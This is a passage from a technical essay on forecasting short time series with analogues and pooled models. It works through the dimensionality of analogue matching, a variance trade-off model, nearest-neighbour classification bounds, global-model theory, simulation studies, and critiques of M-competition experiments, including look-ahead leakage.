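Suppose that D numbers describe each segment, such as its growth rate and how sharply that growth is slowing, and that each number is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that a random library segment lies within a distance e of the target is very roughly e on any one number and roughly e^D on all D numbers. The forecaster therefore needs about (1/e)^D segments to expect one match. Matching to within 0.1 on every number takes about 100 segments if D = 2, 10,000 if D = 4 and a million if D = 6.

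For a single process observed over time, *The prediction of future from the past* (2012) derives the same rule from Kac's lemma. Under this theorem, the average time a system takes to return near a state is one divided by the share of time it spends there. If the atmosphere is in something like its present state for a thousandth of the time, a forecaster has to search about 1,000 past observations to find one match.

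Whether the record contains a similar state depends on the system's effective number of dimensions, which can be much smaller than the number of recorded values. This holds even for a chain of oscillators that moves in a perfectly regular way, because chaos affects only how quickly two similar states drift apart. *The prediction of future from the past* gives tides as a practical case where analogues work.

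Good matches are hard to find for the weather over a whole hemisphere. Lorenz compared maps with about 1,000 grid points at three pressure levels, using five years of twice-daily records, and found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones". In 1994 Van den Dool calculated that it would take a record of about 10^30 years to find two states that match to within observational error over the Northern Hemisphere. With 10 to 100 years of data, close matches are likely only over a small area or when only two or three variables have to match.

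A single series can contain too few close matches for the current pattern. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* compares Pacific sea temperatures up to September 2014 with earlier years and picks the six closest. Three led to an El Niño the following winter and three didn't. By January, their temperatures ranged from 0.3°C below normal to 1.4°C above. The reliable record covers only about 60 years, so the six closest cases make up about a tenth of it and may not be very similar to 2014.

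Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021) derive in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* that the k-th closest analogue is typically at a distance of about (k/N)^(1/D) from the target, for k of at least 2. The table applies this formula to the 20th closest analogue in the library of 500 series and in a smaller library of the 40 series most like the target.

| D | Segments needed for a match within 0.1 | Distance of 20th analogue, 500 series (N = 6,500) | Distance of 20th analogue, 40 series (N = 520) |
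|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Narrowing the library more than triples the distance when D is 2, but raises it by only about half when D is 6. With six dimensions, matches are poor even in the large library, so the forecaster loses less by dropping the unlike series.

The formula also helps in choosing k, the number of analogues. With two dimensions, the 32nd closest analogue is four times as far away as the 2nd, but with eight dimensions it is only 1.4 times as far. Platzer and colleagues therefore suggest using fewer analogues in low dimensions, where the best ones are much better than the rest.

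These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes independent segments. A 24-month series has 13 segments, but at most two that don't overlap, so the library of 500 series may hold little more information than 1,000 independent segments. But D can be much lower than L. A smoothed six-month record, for example, may contain little more than a slope and a bend, in which case a few thousand segments provide many close matches.

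### The trade-off in a simple model

A close match helps only if the matched series goes on to behave like the target. The forecaster has to weigh the noise in a short history against the differences between series, and a simple model makes this trade-off explicit.

Suppose each product in a group has its own constant average monthly sales. These averages vary around the group's overall average with variance τ² (tau squared). Each month's sales also include noise with variance σ² (sigma squared). The forecaster wants to estimate the target product's true average, since that is the best forecast for any future month. "Error" here means the expected squared error of that estimate.

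If the forecaster averages n months of the target's own sales, the noise partly cancels out and the error is

σ²/n

The alternative is to average k other products, each with m months of sales. This estimate has two sources of error. The target differs from the group's overall average, which contributes τ². The k products also give only an estimate of that overall average. Each product's observed average has a variance of τ² + σ²/m around it, and averaging k of them divides this by k. The total is

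τ² + (τ² + σ²/m)/k

Suppose monthly noise has a standard deviation of 10 units (σ² = 100) and product averages have a standard deviation of 4 (τ² = 16). With k = 50 and m = 20, the group average has an error of 16 + 21/50 = 16.4. The target's own average has an error of 16.7 after six months and 14.3 after seven, so the group average is more accurate up to n = 6.

If better matching cuts τ² to 4, the group's error falls to 4.2 and pooling is more accurate for target series up to n = 23. Closer matching therefore lets pooling help with longer series. With many analogues, the break-even length is close to σ²/τ², the ratio of the noise variance to the variance between products.

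Adding more products can't make up for a poor group, because a larger k shrinks only the second part of the error and leaves the first at τ². With τ² = 16 and five products instead of 50, the group forecast is more accurate up to n = 4. An unlimited number of products would extend this only to n = 6.

The forecaster can combine the two estimates, and the best combination weights each one by the inverse of its error. If the errors are A and B, the combined error is 1/(1/A + 1/B), which is always smaller than either A or B.

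| Months of target history (n) | Own average | Group, τ² = 16 | Best combination, τ² = 16 | Group, τ² = 4 | Best combination, τ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 16.4 | 12.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 8.3 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 24 | 4.2 | 16.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 16.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

At six months, with τ² = 16, the two estimates are about equally good, and combining them halves the error. At 60 months, combining them reduces the error by only about 9% compared with the target's own average. The model therefore supports the claim that pooling helps short targets most, but it has no cutoff length beyond which other series become useless.

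The gain will look smaller in a test against actual sales, because next month's sales contain fresh noise that no method can predict. That noise adds 100 to each method's mean squared error. With six months of history, the combination lowers the measured error from 116.7 to 108.3, or by 7%, even though it halves the squared error in estimating the average. A study with few series could easily miss such a gain.

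The forecaster needs τ² and σ² to find the best weights, and can estimate them from the collection itself. In the example, the observed averages of the 50 products should have a variance of about 21. Noise accounts for 100/20 = 5 of that, leaving 16 for real differences between products. Methods that estimate the weights from the data are called empirical Bayes.

*Forecasting with panel data* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2024) compares individual, pooled, combined and empirical Bayes forecasts in simulations and on house prices and consumer price inflation. Empirical Bayes and combination methods did best overall and rarely gave the least accurate forecast for an individual series. The models included explanatory variables, so the advantage of combining isn't limited to products with steady averages.

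The estimate of τ² can still be wrong for a target that doesn't belong to the group. Suppose the forecaster gives the two estimates equal weight at six months, but the appropriate τ² for this target is 64 instead of 16. The combined error is then about 20.5, worse than the 16.7 from ignoring the group. The forecaster may not be able to detect the mistake from six months of noisy data.

### Trends, shared shocks and noisy matches

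The simple model leaves out trends, so it probably understates how much a short target can gain from pooling. When a forecaster fits a straight line to six months of sales and extends it three months ahead, noise alone produces an error of about 190, compared with 17 for a steady average. With 24 months of data, the line's error is about 22. Trends estimated from short records are so unreliable that even a mediocre group may give a better forecast. But the group's forecast also gets worse if its products have different trends, because the differences grow with the horizon.

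Pooling helps less when products share shocks. The model assumes that deviations in different products are independent, so averaging cancels them out. But if all 50 records come from the same boom, all 50 may be too high, and increasing k doesn't help. In the example, a common error with a variance of only 9 raises the group's error to 25.4, so the group average is more accurate only up to n = 3 instead of n = 6. Taking analogues from many different years reduces this risk.

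The model also takes the group as given, whereas an analogue search has to find it from the target's noisy data. The search can partly correct for that noise.

Suppose a large library has the same σ² and τ² as before and an overall average of 100 units a month. The target has averaged 110 over six months, and the forecaster picks library segments that also averaged about 110. Some belong to products that really sell 110 a month. Others belong to products that usually sell less and had a lucky half-year, or usually sell more and had an unlucky one. The lucky products outnumber the unlucky ones because true averages cluster around 100, so the later sales of the matched products will average about 105.

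That is also the best weighted combination of the target's 110 and the library's 100, and the search finds it without an estimate of τ² or σ². With an unlimited library, the search's error at six months would be 8.2. With 50 analogues and one month of continuation from each, it is about 10.3, still lower than the error from using either the target's own average or the group's.

This works only if the library segments are as noisy as the target's record. If the forecaster smooths the library heavily but not the target, segments at 110 will mostly come from products that really sell 110. The forecast will then be 110, no better than the target's own average.

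The calculation also shows that pooling can greatly reduce the error when the history is short, but only if the products in the library are alike. As n falls, the match becomes less informative and the analogue forecast moves towards the library average. With one month of history, the target alone gives an error of 100. A very large library reduces this to 13.8 if its products are similar (τ² = 16), but only to 80 if they vary widely (τ² = 400). With six months of history, the varied library reduces the error only from 16.7 to 16.0.

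In this example, however, the search matches on one number, the six-month average. A search that compares six separate months has to match the noise in each month, which raises D and makes close matches rare. The forecaster can often do better by matching on a few stable summaries of the segment than by matching on every fluctuation.

### When a short record is enough to identify a pattern

The library may instead contain a few distinct patterns, and the forecaster then has to decide which one the target is following. A very short target makes this difficult, just as it makes modeling difficult. Suppose two patterns' monthly sales differ by 10 units, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Even if the forecaster knows both patterns exactly, two months of data will be closer to the wrong one 24% of the time. This falls to 16% with four months, 8% with eight, and 2% with 16.

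*A Latent Source Model for Nonparametric Time Series Classification* (Chen, Nikolov and Shah, 2013) analyses this problem for any number of patterns. Chen and colleagues wanted to predict whether a news topic on Twitter would become a "trending topic". This is a classification problem, since the answer is yes or no rather than a future value.

The latent source model assumes r unknown patterns, called latent sources, each with one of two labels. Each series is a randomly chosen source, shifted in time by up to Δ steps, plus noise. The forecaster has only a library of N labelled past series and does not need to estimate the sources. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new series the label of the library series closest to its first L observations.

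Chen, Nikolov and Shah prove that if N > βr log r, for some number β greater than 1, the probability of a wrong label is at most

(2Δ + 1) × N × exp(−G/(16σ²)) + r^(1−β)

Here σ measures the noise, and G is the smallest squared distance, summed over L observations, between any two library series with opposite labels across all allowed time shifts.

The second term is the chance that the library has no example of some source. With 20 equally common sources and β = 2, a library of 120 series keeps it to 5%. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) restates the model with a separate probability for each source. If the rarest of the 20 sources produces 1% of series instead of 5%, the required library grows fivefold, to about 600. A retailer with plenty of examples of steady growth may therefore still have too few of a sudden collapse in sales.

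The first term is the chance of matching a series with the wrong label. It falls as G grows, and G grows as the observed record gets longer. For the library of 120 series with no time shifts, holding this term to 5% requires G to be about 125σ². If series with opposite labels differ by four times the noise level every month, eight months are enough. If they differ by only twice the noise level, the guarantee requires 32 months.

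These lengths come from a worst-case bound, so the classifier may work with less data. A larger library requires more history because each added series is another chance of a false match, but the requirement grows slowly. With 100 times as many series, it rises from eight months to 13.

Sales forecasting needs a stricter version of the condition than classification does. Confusing two patterns with the same label does no harm in classification, but a forecaster has to distinguish any two patterns that lead to different sales. If two products sell identically for eight months and then diverge at Christmas, G is zero over those eight months. The forecaster then can't tell from the sales record alone which product to follow, however large the library is.

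For short records, Chen and colleagues recommend a weighted vote among many library series, with closer series counting more. The closest series may have the wrong label by chance, but several other close series can outvote it. In their simulation, with 200 sources and about 8,500 library series, weighted voting made fewer mistakes than the nearest neighbour when the target was short. As the target's length increased, both methods approached the accuracy of a classifier given the sources. This is a good reason not to use only the nearest neighbour (k = 1) for a short target.

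Chen and colleagues then applied weighted voting to 500 Twitter topics that had trended and 500 that hadn't, using half as the library and half as the test. One choice of settings caught 95% of the trending topics and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. It detected trends before Twitter did 79% of the time, on average by 1 hour and 26 minutes. They tried many settings, so the best results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. They also used equal numbers of trending and non-trending topics, whereas a forecaster in live use might face many more that never trend.

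### Pooling series that aren't alike

In the simple model, differences between series only harm the pooled forecasts, but a more flexible model can learn to treat different series differently. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) proves that a global model can match the forecasts of separate within-series models without assuming that the series are similar.

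To see why, suppose a retailer fits a separate model to each of 300 products and uses it to forecast that product from its history. A single function can reproduce all 300 forecasts by mapping each history to the corresponding forecast. This works even if two products have identical histories, because the same fitting method would have given them identical forecasts.

The proof shows that such a function exists, but it doesn't give the retailer a way to find a good one. It also assumes that the function can use the whole history. Suppose instead that the function uses only the last four months, and that two products have identical histories over those months but different ones before then. A shared function has to give both products the same forecast, even though separate models may give them different ones.

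An analogue search with L = 4 has this limitation. Montero-Manso and Hyndman recommend giving global models a longer memory, but that isn't possible for a target with only four observations.

They also compare how badly each approach can overfit, meaning how much larger its errors can be on new data than on the data used for fitting. They scale errors to lie between 0 and 1 and assume independent series. With probability 1 − δ, the difference is less than

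√[(log C + log(2/δ)) / (2 × total number of effectively independent observations)]

C is the number of functions, or combinations of functions, among which the method chooses. With 100 series of 20 observations each, the total is 2,000. If the forecaster chooses among 1,000 candidate functions separately for each series, C is 1,000 to the power of 100, and the limit at δ = 0.05 is about 0.42. A global model that chooses one of 1,000 functions for all the series has a limit of 0.05, which rises only to 0.09 if it chooses among a trillion functions.

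The advantage shrinks as the series get longer. With 200 observations in each series, the limit is 0.13 for the separate models and 0.02 for the global model with 1,000 candidates. This agrees with the simple model, but for a different reason. Here, fitting each series separately requires many more choices, and short series provide little data for each one.

A method with a better limit can still have larger errors, because the limits bound the error rather than predict it. The limits also apply to the average error over all the series. For a single series, if both approaches choose among the same functions, the separate model has the better worst-case limit because it only has to fit that series.

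Similarity still matters because it affects how well the global model fits the known data. One simple function can fit all the products if they behave alike. Otherwise, the forecaster has to use a more complex function or accept a poor fit. Montero-Manso and Hyndman show that similarity isn't strictly necessary, but it helps when there isn't enough data to find a complex function.

Their argument covers analogue forecasting less directly. They left nearest-neighbour methods out of their experiments because of the computing time, although they expected similar results. They also consider dividing the series into groups and fitting one model to each, which lies between fully separate and fully global modelling. Their worst-case limits apply if the forecaster fixes the groups before seeing the data. An analogue search uses the data to choose a new group for every target, and the limits become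 too loose to be useful when groups depend on the data.

Neubauer and Filzmoser developed their neighbour-based method for forecasters who have short series and too few of them to fit a flexible global model.

### Simulations with known likeness

With real data, it is hard to tell whether pooling helped because the series were short, because they were alike, or because the model happened to suit them. A simulation can vary these factors one at a time. *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara, 2020) compares global models with models fitted to each series separately, using collections of series generated from known formulas.

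The simplest simulation by Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara uses AR(3) series, in which each value is a weighted sum of the previous three values plus noise. They generated 1,000 homogeneous collections, in which all series have the same weights but different noise, and 1,000 heterogeneous collections, in which each series has its own weights. They then forecast three steps ahead.

The table gives their average errors as SMAPE, which is the forecast's miss as a percentage of the average size of the forecast and the actual value. Lower is better, and the comparison is between methods within a row. The pooled linear model is a regression on three past values. The small separate models are regressions on two, and the large ones use ten. The neural network learns from all the series at once.

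| Collection | Pooled linear model | Pooled neural network | Small separate models | Large separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 like series, 18 points each | 17.71 | 18.12 | 18.79 | 32.92 |
| 100 like series, 180 points each | 21.07 | 21.22 | 21.17 | 21.63 |
| 100 unlike series, 180 points each | 21.72 | 20.88 | 19.93 | 20.34 |

With 18 points per series, pooling beats the small separate models by about 6% and the large ones by a wide margin. Separate models that use three past values, the correct number, have an error of 19.53, which is worse than that of the slightly too simple models that use two. With 180 points per series, the differences almost disappear. Pooling helps most when series are short, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which model the forecaster would otherwise have used.

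Pooling can recover nearly all the information lost when records are short. The 100 short series contain 1,800 observations. When Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara put that many observations into one long series, the correct separate model had an error of 17.47, only slightly lower than the 17.71 from pooling the short series. But pooling needs enough series to work this well. In collections with only a few 18-point series, the small separate models had the lowest error.

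The result reversed for unlike series. With 180 points in each series, the small separate models beat the pooled linear model, with an error of 19.93 against 21.72, because one set of weights can't fit series that follow different rules. The neural network's error fell between the two, since it can adapt somewhat to the series it is given. When the unlike series were short, both the pooled linear model and the neural network did better than the large separate models.

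In a second setup, separate models can do about as well as pooled ones despite a short history. Each value depends only on the value one season earlier, so a separate model of the correct form has one weight to estimate. With 24 points per series, its error was 4.90, compared with 4.86 for the best pooled model and 4.93 for the pooled linear model. Even at this length, other series add almost nothing if the forecaster knows the right form and it has only one parameter. In practice the form is rarely known. Separate models had an error of 7.69 when they used 12 past values, and 8.88 when they had the wrong form and used only three recent values.

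Flexible pooled models do better when the process behind the series is more complicated. In one simulation, each series switches between two rules when it crosses a threshold. Even with 100 unlike series of 240 points each, a pooled model based on decision trees had an error of 25.82, compared with 29.10 for separate models of the correct form. The separate models had too many parameters for the data. This supports Montero-Manso and Hyndman's point that pooling can help even when the series are not similar.

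Identifying which series belong together can reduce forecast error further. Hewamalage and colleagues generated series from four versions of a chaotic process and gave the models a label showing which version had produced each one. The neural network's error fell from 38.27 to 36.68 and the tree model's from 37.39 to 37.05, but the pooled linear model didn't improve.

Similarity is much more clear-cut in the simulations than in real retail data. In the homogeneous collections, every series follows the same unchanging rule, while in the heterogeneous ones each series follows a different rule. Real products probably lie between these extremes, and their behaviour may change over time. The experiments can show that pooling is more accurate when series are more alike, all else being equal, but they don't measure how alike a retailer's kettles and toasters are.

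The series within each collection are also the same length, so the simulations don't test forecasting a short series from a library of long ones. None of the pooled methods is an analogue search, so the results don't show whether ignoring dissimilar series makes up for the difficulty of identifying them from a short record.

A simulation in *Determining analogies based on the integration of multiple information sources* (2018) compares three ways to choose which series to group together, using their past patterns, the factors that drive them (such as economic conditions), or both. A Bayesian method then produces the forecasts by pooling information within each group.

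*Segmentation Approaches for the Identification of Analogies in a Forecasting Context* (Lu, 2018) describes a simulation study with 30 datasets at each of five noise levels and 30 series in each dataset. The standard deviation of the noise in the series rose from 0.35 to 1.15, which increased its variance almost elevenfold, while the noise in the driving factors stayed at 0.35. The results cover six series lengths and forecasts from one to six steps ahead.

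Using both kinds of information recovered the true groups more reliably at every noise level, which made short-horizon forecasts more accurate. The advantage makes sense because noise in a sales record obscures its pattern but not other facts about the product. The buyer knows that the kettle is a kitchen appliance, what it costs and when it went on sale, and can use these facts to narrow the library before the kettle has much of a sales history.

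The simulation probably favours this approach, because the driving factors determined the groups and the forecaster could measure those factors with little noise. A product's price or category may be much less useful for predicting its future sales. But the study found a similar improvement on real data, in forecasts of personal income tax liabilities for 208 US series.

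## Tests on forecasting-competition data

Forecasting competitions provide thousands of real series with known outcomes that were not designed to be similar or different. Kang and colleagues tested their method on 3,830 series from the M1 and M3 competitions, using series from the M4 competition as their library.

| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target series | 826 | 959 | 2,045 |
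| Shortest target (observations) | 9 | 10 | 30 |
| Median target (observations) | 17.5 | 44 | 108 |
| Horizon h | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Library series | 23,000 | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| Median library series (observations) | 29 | 88 | 202 |

The target series cover very different subjects. According to the International Institute of Forecasters, demographic series make up 38% of M3's yearly data, macroeconomic series 44% of its quarterly data, and microeconomic series a third of its monthly data. The M4 library is just as mixed, and Kang and colleagues searched all the M4 series of the same frequency for each target.

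To see how much the length of the history matters, they also forecast the same series from shortened records. They kept only the last 6, 10, 14 and so on up to 34 years of the yearly series, and the last three to ten years of the others. This is a good design because comparing naturally short series with naturally long ones could pick up other differences between the two groups. But only the yearly series were cut to as few as six observations. The shortest monthly records still had 30 to 36 months, so the experiment has no seasonal target like the kettle, which had eight months of sales.

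Shortening a target also enlarges its library, because a library series needs at least L + h values. For a target with six years of history, each library series needs 12 values, and *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) reports that every yearly series in M4 has at least 13. A target with 23 years of history raises the requirement to 29, which rules out about half the yearly library.

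The benchmarks were four methods that use only the history of the series being forecast. The first automatically picks the best exponential smoothing model for each series, and the second does the same with ARIMA models. The third was the Theta method, which won the M3 competition, and the fourth was an unweighted average of the forecasts from three exponential smoothing models.

### Many analogues, roughly matched

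The number of analogues, k, made a large difference up to about 50 and almost none after that. These are the average errors (MASE) with DTW as the distance:

| k | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.345 | 1.440 | 1.080 | 1.659 |
| 5 | 2.948 | 1.316 | 0.971 | 1.484 |
| 10 | 2.846 | 1.297 | 0.950 | 1.446 |
| 50 | 2.781 | 1.257 | 0.935 | 1.414 |
| 100 | 2.777 | 1.254 | 0.936 | 1.413 |
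| 500 | 2.783 | 1.250 | 0.932 | 1.411 |
| 1,000 | 2.805 | 1.250 | 0.932 | 1.416 |

Yearly series have a disproportionate effect on the last column. They make up 22% of the targets but over 40% of the total error, because their scaled errors are much larger.

Kang and colleagues chose k = 500, which gave DTW an overall error of 1.411, compared with 1.420 for absolute distance and 1.421 for Euclidean distance. They then ranked the methods on each series and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. The difference was significant only for monthly data, where DTW also added the most computing time. For most users, an improvement of less than 1% won't be worth the extra computing time.

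Neither the distance measure nor the exact choice of analogues matters much, which is odd for a method based on finding similar histories. This is probably because the median of 500 continuations is close to the typical path of any series with roughly the target's recent growth. If so, much of the benefit comes from pulling the forecast towards what series usually do, as in the simple model of product averages, and less from finding close matches. Matching still seems to help, since the yearly error starts to rise again by k = 1,000. Forecasts from 500 randomly chosen library series would show how much, but Kang and colleagues don't report any.

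Seasonal adjustment and smoothing affected accuracy far more than the distance measure did. With k = 500 and the best amount of smoothing Kang and colleagues tried, these two steps cut the error by 17% on quarterly data (from 1.504 to 1.246) and by 20% on monthly data (from 1.153 to 0.922). On yearly data, which have no seasons, the cut was only 2%. This suggests that seasonal adjustment accounted for most of the improvement, although they didn't test the two steps separately.

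Without these steps, a large k also made the forecasts worse. The monthly error was lowest at k = 50, at 1.122, and rose to 1.171 at k = 1,000. This may be because few library series resemble the target in both trend and season, so a long list of analogues includes many poor matches.

### Did short targets gain most?

On yearly data, the analogue method had a lower average error than all four competitors at every history length. Its ranks were significantly better than theirs for short histories, but did not differ significantly from the best competitor's for medium and long ones. This seems to support the claim that the method helps most when the target series is short.

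The average errors fit the claim less well. Exponential smoothing was most accurate on yearly data when it used only the last 14 years, whereas the analogue method did better with more history. Cutting long records down to 14 years therefore narrowed the analogue method's lead over exponential smoothing. Theta's error hardly changed with length, so the lead over Theta also shrank as the records got shorter. ARIMA and the average of smoothing models did improve with more data, as within-series methods should if the claim is right. Ranks and averages can disagree like this because one very bad forecast can raise a method's average error a lot but counts as only one last place in the rankings.

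The quarterly results are clearer evidence against the claim. The method was competitive only for series with more than about four years of data, and even then Theta was slightly more accurate on average. On monthly data, the method tied with exponential smoothing, and both beat the other three methods.

The number of observations can't explain the contrast between yearly and quarterly data. A yearly series cut to 14 years has 14 observations and a quarterly series cut to three years has 12, yet the method did better than the alternatives on one and worse on the other.

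Seasonality is a plausible cause. The method borrows the trend from the library but, like a within-series model, estimates the seasonal pattern from the target alone, and this is the estimate that a short record harms most. The seasonality test described earlier adds to the problem because it can miss a real seasonal pattern in a short series. Suppose a product sells 90, 90, 90 and 130 units in the four quarters of every year. Over 12 quarters, the correlation between values a year apart is 0.67 (below 1 because the first four values have no predecessor), and the threshold for calling the series seasonal is 0.57. If noise makes up a quarter of the total variation, the correlation drops to about 0.50 and the threshold to about 0.53, so the series fails the test.

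The library segments for this target have 20 quarters because they include the continuation. With the same pattern and noise as the target, their correlation is about 0.60, above the threshold of 0.42, so the method removes the fourth-quarter peak from them but leaves it in the target. With four years of data, the target would also pass, at 0.56 against a threshold of 0.47. Kang and colleagues found that the method becomes competitive at about that length.

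The match may be a coincidence, and seasonality can't be the whole explanation. Exponential smoothing also has to estimate the seasonal pattern from the target series alone. The method should also do poorly on monthly series with three years of data, which have twelve seasonal effects to estimate, but on monthly data it was about as accurate as exponential smoothing. The yearly series also differ in subject, since many are demographic, and populations tend to follow smooth trends that other populations have followed before. Taking the seasonal pattern from the library as well would help separate these explanations.

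The experiment shows that a very large library can be useful even if it isn't homogeneous, but it doesn't test the claim about homogeneous libraries.

### Averaging with exponential smoothing

The simple average of the analogue and exponential smoothing forecasts was the most accurate forecast in the study. It ranked first in all nine comparisons (three frequencies, each with short, medium and long histories) and was significantly better than exponential smoothing, Theta and the average of smoothing models in every one. It was about as accurate as the analogue forecast alone on yearly data and clearly more accurate than either of its components on quarterly and monthly data.

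The theory of combining forecasts predicts this when two methods make different mistakes. Averaging the analogue forecast with ARIMA, Theta or the average of smoothing models gave the same accuracy or worse. Averaging any two decent forecasts tends to improve accuracy, but Kang and colleagues don't report an average of two within-series models from different families, such as exponential smoothing and ARIMA. So it isn't clear how much of the gain required a library of 95,000 series.

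The combination did well on prediction intervals too. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the outcome, how wide they were, and their interval scores.

| | Coverage (goal 95%) | Width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly: exponential smoothing | 81.6% | 12.0 | 37.0 |
| Yearly: analogues | 88.7% | 13.6 | 26.4 |
| Yearly: average of the two | 89.6% | 12.8 | 26.8 |
| Quarterly: exponential smoothing | 85.1% | 4.8 | 13.0 |
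| Quarterly: analogues | 86.9% | 5.8 | 12.8 |
| Quarterly: average of the two | 89.9% | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Monthly: exponential smoothing | 90.7% | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Monthly: analogues | 90.5% | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| Monthly: average of the two | 93.1% | 4.6 | 6.6 |

On yearly data, the analogue intervals were much better than those from exponential smoothing, with a 29% lower score. On the other two frequencies, the two methods had similar scores.

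A buyer who wants to avoid running out of stock cares mostly about the interval's upper limit, which should exceed the outcome 97.5% of the time. The analogue method's upper limit did so for 94.6% of yearly outcomes, compared with 86.8% for exponential smoothing. On monthly data the figures were 95.9% and 94.2%. The analogue method's intervals were also 13% wider on yearly and monthly data and 20% wider on quarterly data, so a buyer using them would hold more stock. Kang and colleagues describe the increase as minimal, but it isn't for a product that is expensive to store.

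### Problems with the design

Kang and colleagues chose the distance measure, k, the median and the amount of smoothing by comparing errors on the same 3,830 series that they later used to test their method against four others. They did not tune the other four in this way. The advantage is probably small, because the error barely changes between k = 50 and k = 1,000, and the final choice of smoothing lowered it by 1% on monthly data and 0.3% on the rest. The advantage could decide a close comparison on monthly data, but it is unlikely to account for the result on short yearly series.

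A harder problem is that Kang and colleagues probably broke the look-ahead rule. Agathangelou and colleagues report that the M4 organisers drew their series at random from a database of 900,000 on 28 December 2017. If a yearly series ran up to the time of the draw, the continuation Kang and colleagues used covers roughly 2012 to 2017, more than a decade after M3's results came out.

Tests on competition data overstate the method's accuracy if the library covers the same events as the targets. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) describe this problem for large pretrained forecasting models in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. A model trained on the German stock index through the crash of 2020 can reproduce the crash when it forecasts the American index for the same weeks, because the same shock hit both. They call this indirect leakage, and it can happen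 even if the test series never appears in the training data.

Kang and colleagues keep only the latest values of each library series, which probably protects them from the worst of this leakage. A segment that ends in 2017 mostly covers years after the target's outcomes, so it can't reveal a recession that the target was about to enter. The risk comes from segments of M4 series that ended in the 1980s or 1990s. Researchers could use the starting dates that M4's organisers published later to rerun the experiment with only continuations that were complete before each forecast. *Which Histories Matter for Time Series Forecasting?* applies this rule to its own searches.

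The M4 library might also contain copies of M1 or M3 series, and Kang and colleagues don't mention checking for them. The check with *tsdataleaks* covered only repeats within the yearly M1 data, so it couldn't have found them. But copies probably don't explain the results, because a single copy would be only one of 500 values in the median. If copies were common, using only the closest match (k = 1) should also have been very accurate, but it was by far the worst setting.

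Near-copies seem to be rarer at the frequencies used here than in M4's daily data, where they produced most of Ingel and colleagues' apparent success. Their search for almost perfectly correlated segments found a usable match for 12.3% of the daily series, 2.8% of the monthly, 1.9% of the quarterly and 0.8% of the yearly ones.

In these tests, a single analogue was of little use unless it was a near-copy of the target series. With a correlation threshold of 0.999, analogues supplied the forecasts for 794 daily series, with an average MASE of 0.21. Lowering the threshold to 0.99 raised the number to 1,772, and the average MASE for the 978 added series works out at about 3.7. The overall score, which includes conventional forecasts for the remaining series, worsened from 0.863 to 0.876. For the added series, then, analogues with a correlation of at least 0.99 over 14 days predicted the next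 14 days less accurately than a handful of conventional models.

### Borrowing a neighbour's model

The forecaster can also borrow a fitted model from a similar series without copying the values that followed in that series. Suppose a smart fridge that sells meals has ten weeks of records and a similar fridge has 70. The forecaster fits exponential smoothing to the longer record, keeps the parameters, and runs the model on the newer fridge's ten weeks. The newer fridge's own sales then determine the level of the forecast, and the longer record supplies the parameters, which are hard to estimate from ten weeks. Neubauer and Filzmoser's method averages several such forecasts.

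They compared nine versions, including two that average the continuations as an ordinary analogue forecast does. Their main interest was a set of 43 smart fridges with weekly food demand. The records ran from 2 to 78 weeks and averaged 33. These are the errors one week ahead, in units of demand:

| Method | Mean absolute error, average over fridges | Median over fridges |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging neighbours' models | 8.52 | 6.92 |
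| Exponential smoothing | 8.66 | 7.82 |
| ARIMA | 9.88 | 9.72 |
| One regression for all fridges | 9.44 | 7.39 |

The average gain over exponential smoothing is 1.6%. The best version weighted each neighbour's model by how well it would have forecast the target's own past. Relative to exponential smoothing, its squared error was 15% lower on the median fridge but 8% higher on average, because its forecasts for a few fridges were badly wrong. An overall test on the 43 fridges found significant differences among the methods, but no pair differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons, so borrowing models may have made no difference.

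The two versions that averaged continuations did worse, beating exponential smoothing on only about 36% and 38% of the fridges. The versions that used neighbours' models but left out the target's own model also performed poorly, so even a very short record contained useful information that the neighbours couldn't supply.

The libraries are too different for this result to contradict Kang and colleagues. A fridge has at most 42 neighbours, and Neubauer and Filzmoser average at most 20 of them. In the competition data, forecasts from ten or fewer analogues were clearly worse than forecasts from 50. A buyer with a few dozen related products has a library closer in size to the fridge data than to M4, and should probably try borrowing parameters before borrowing continuations.

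All 43 series come from the same business, yet Neubauer and Filzmoser describe them as heterogeneous. The homogeneity that matters here is that series continue alike, and sharing an industry evidently doesn't ensure that.

Even a direct measure of likeness was a poor predictor of which fridges' forecasts would improve. For four fridges, Neubauer and Filzmoser measured how far the neighbours' forecast distributions lay from the target's own. The distance was about 3 for fridges 3 and 15, about 5 for fridge 29, and 12.5 for fridge 27. Fridge 27's mean absolute error was 13.2 with the best version, compared with 15.5 for exponential smoothing, although they conclude that it was too unlike the others to benefit. Fridge 15 had much closer neighbours, but its error rose from 11.7 to 12.2. Four fridges are too few to settle the question, but these results don't support choosing a method by likeness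 alone.

The other four datasets had longer series: monthly data from M3, a tourism competition, the CIF 2016 competition and a set of hospital patient counts. Averaging neighbours' models beat exponential smoothing by 3% on M3 and 5% on the hospital data over the full forecast horizon. One month ahead, it was slightly worse than exponential smoothing on M3 and matched it on the hospital data. Tests across the datasets found no significant differences.

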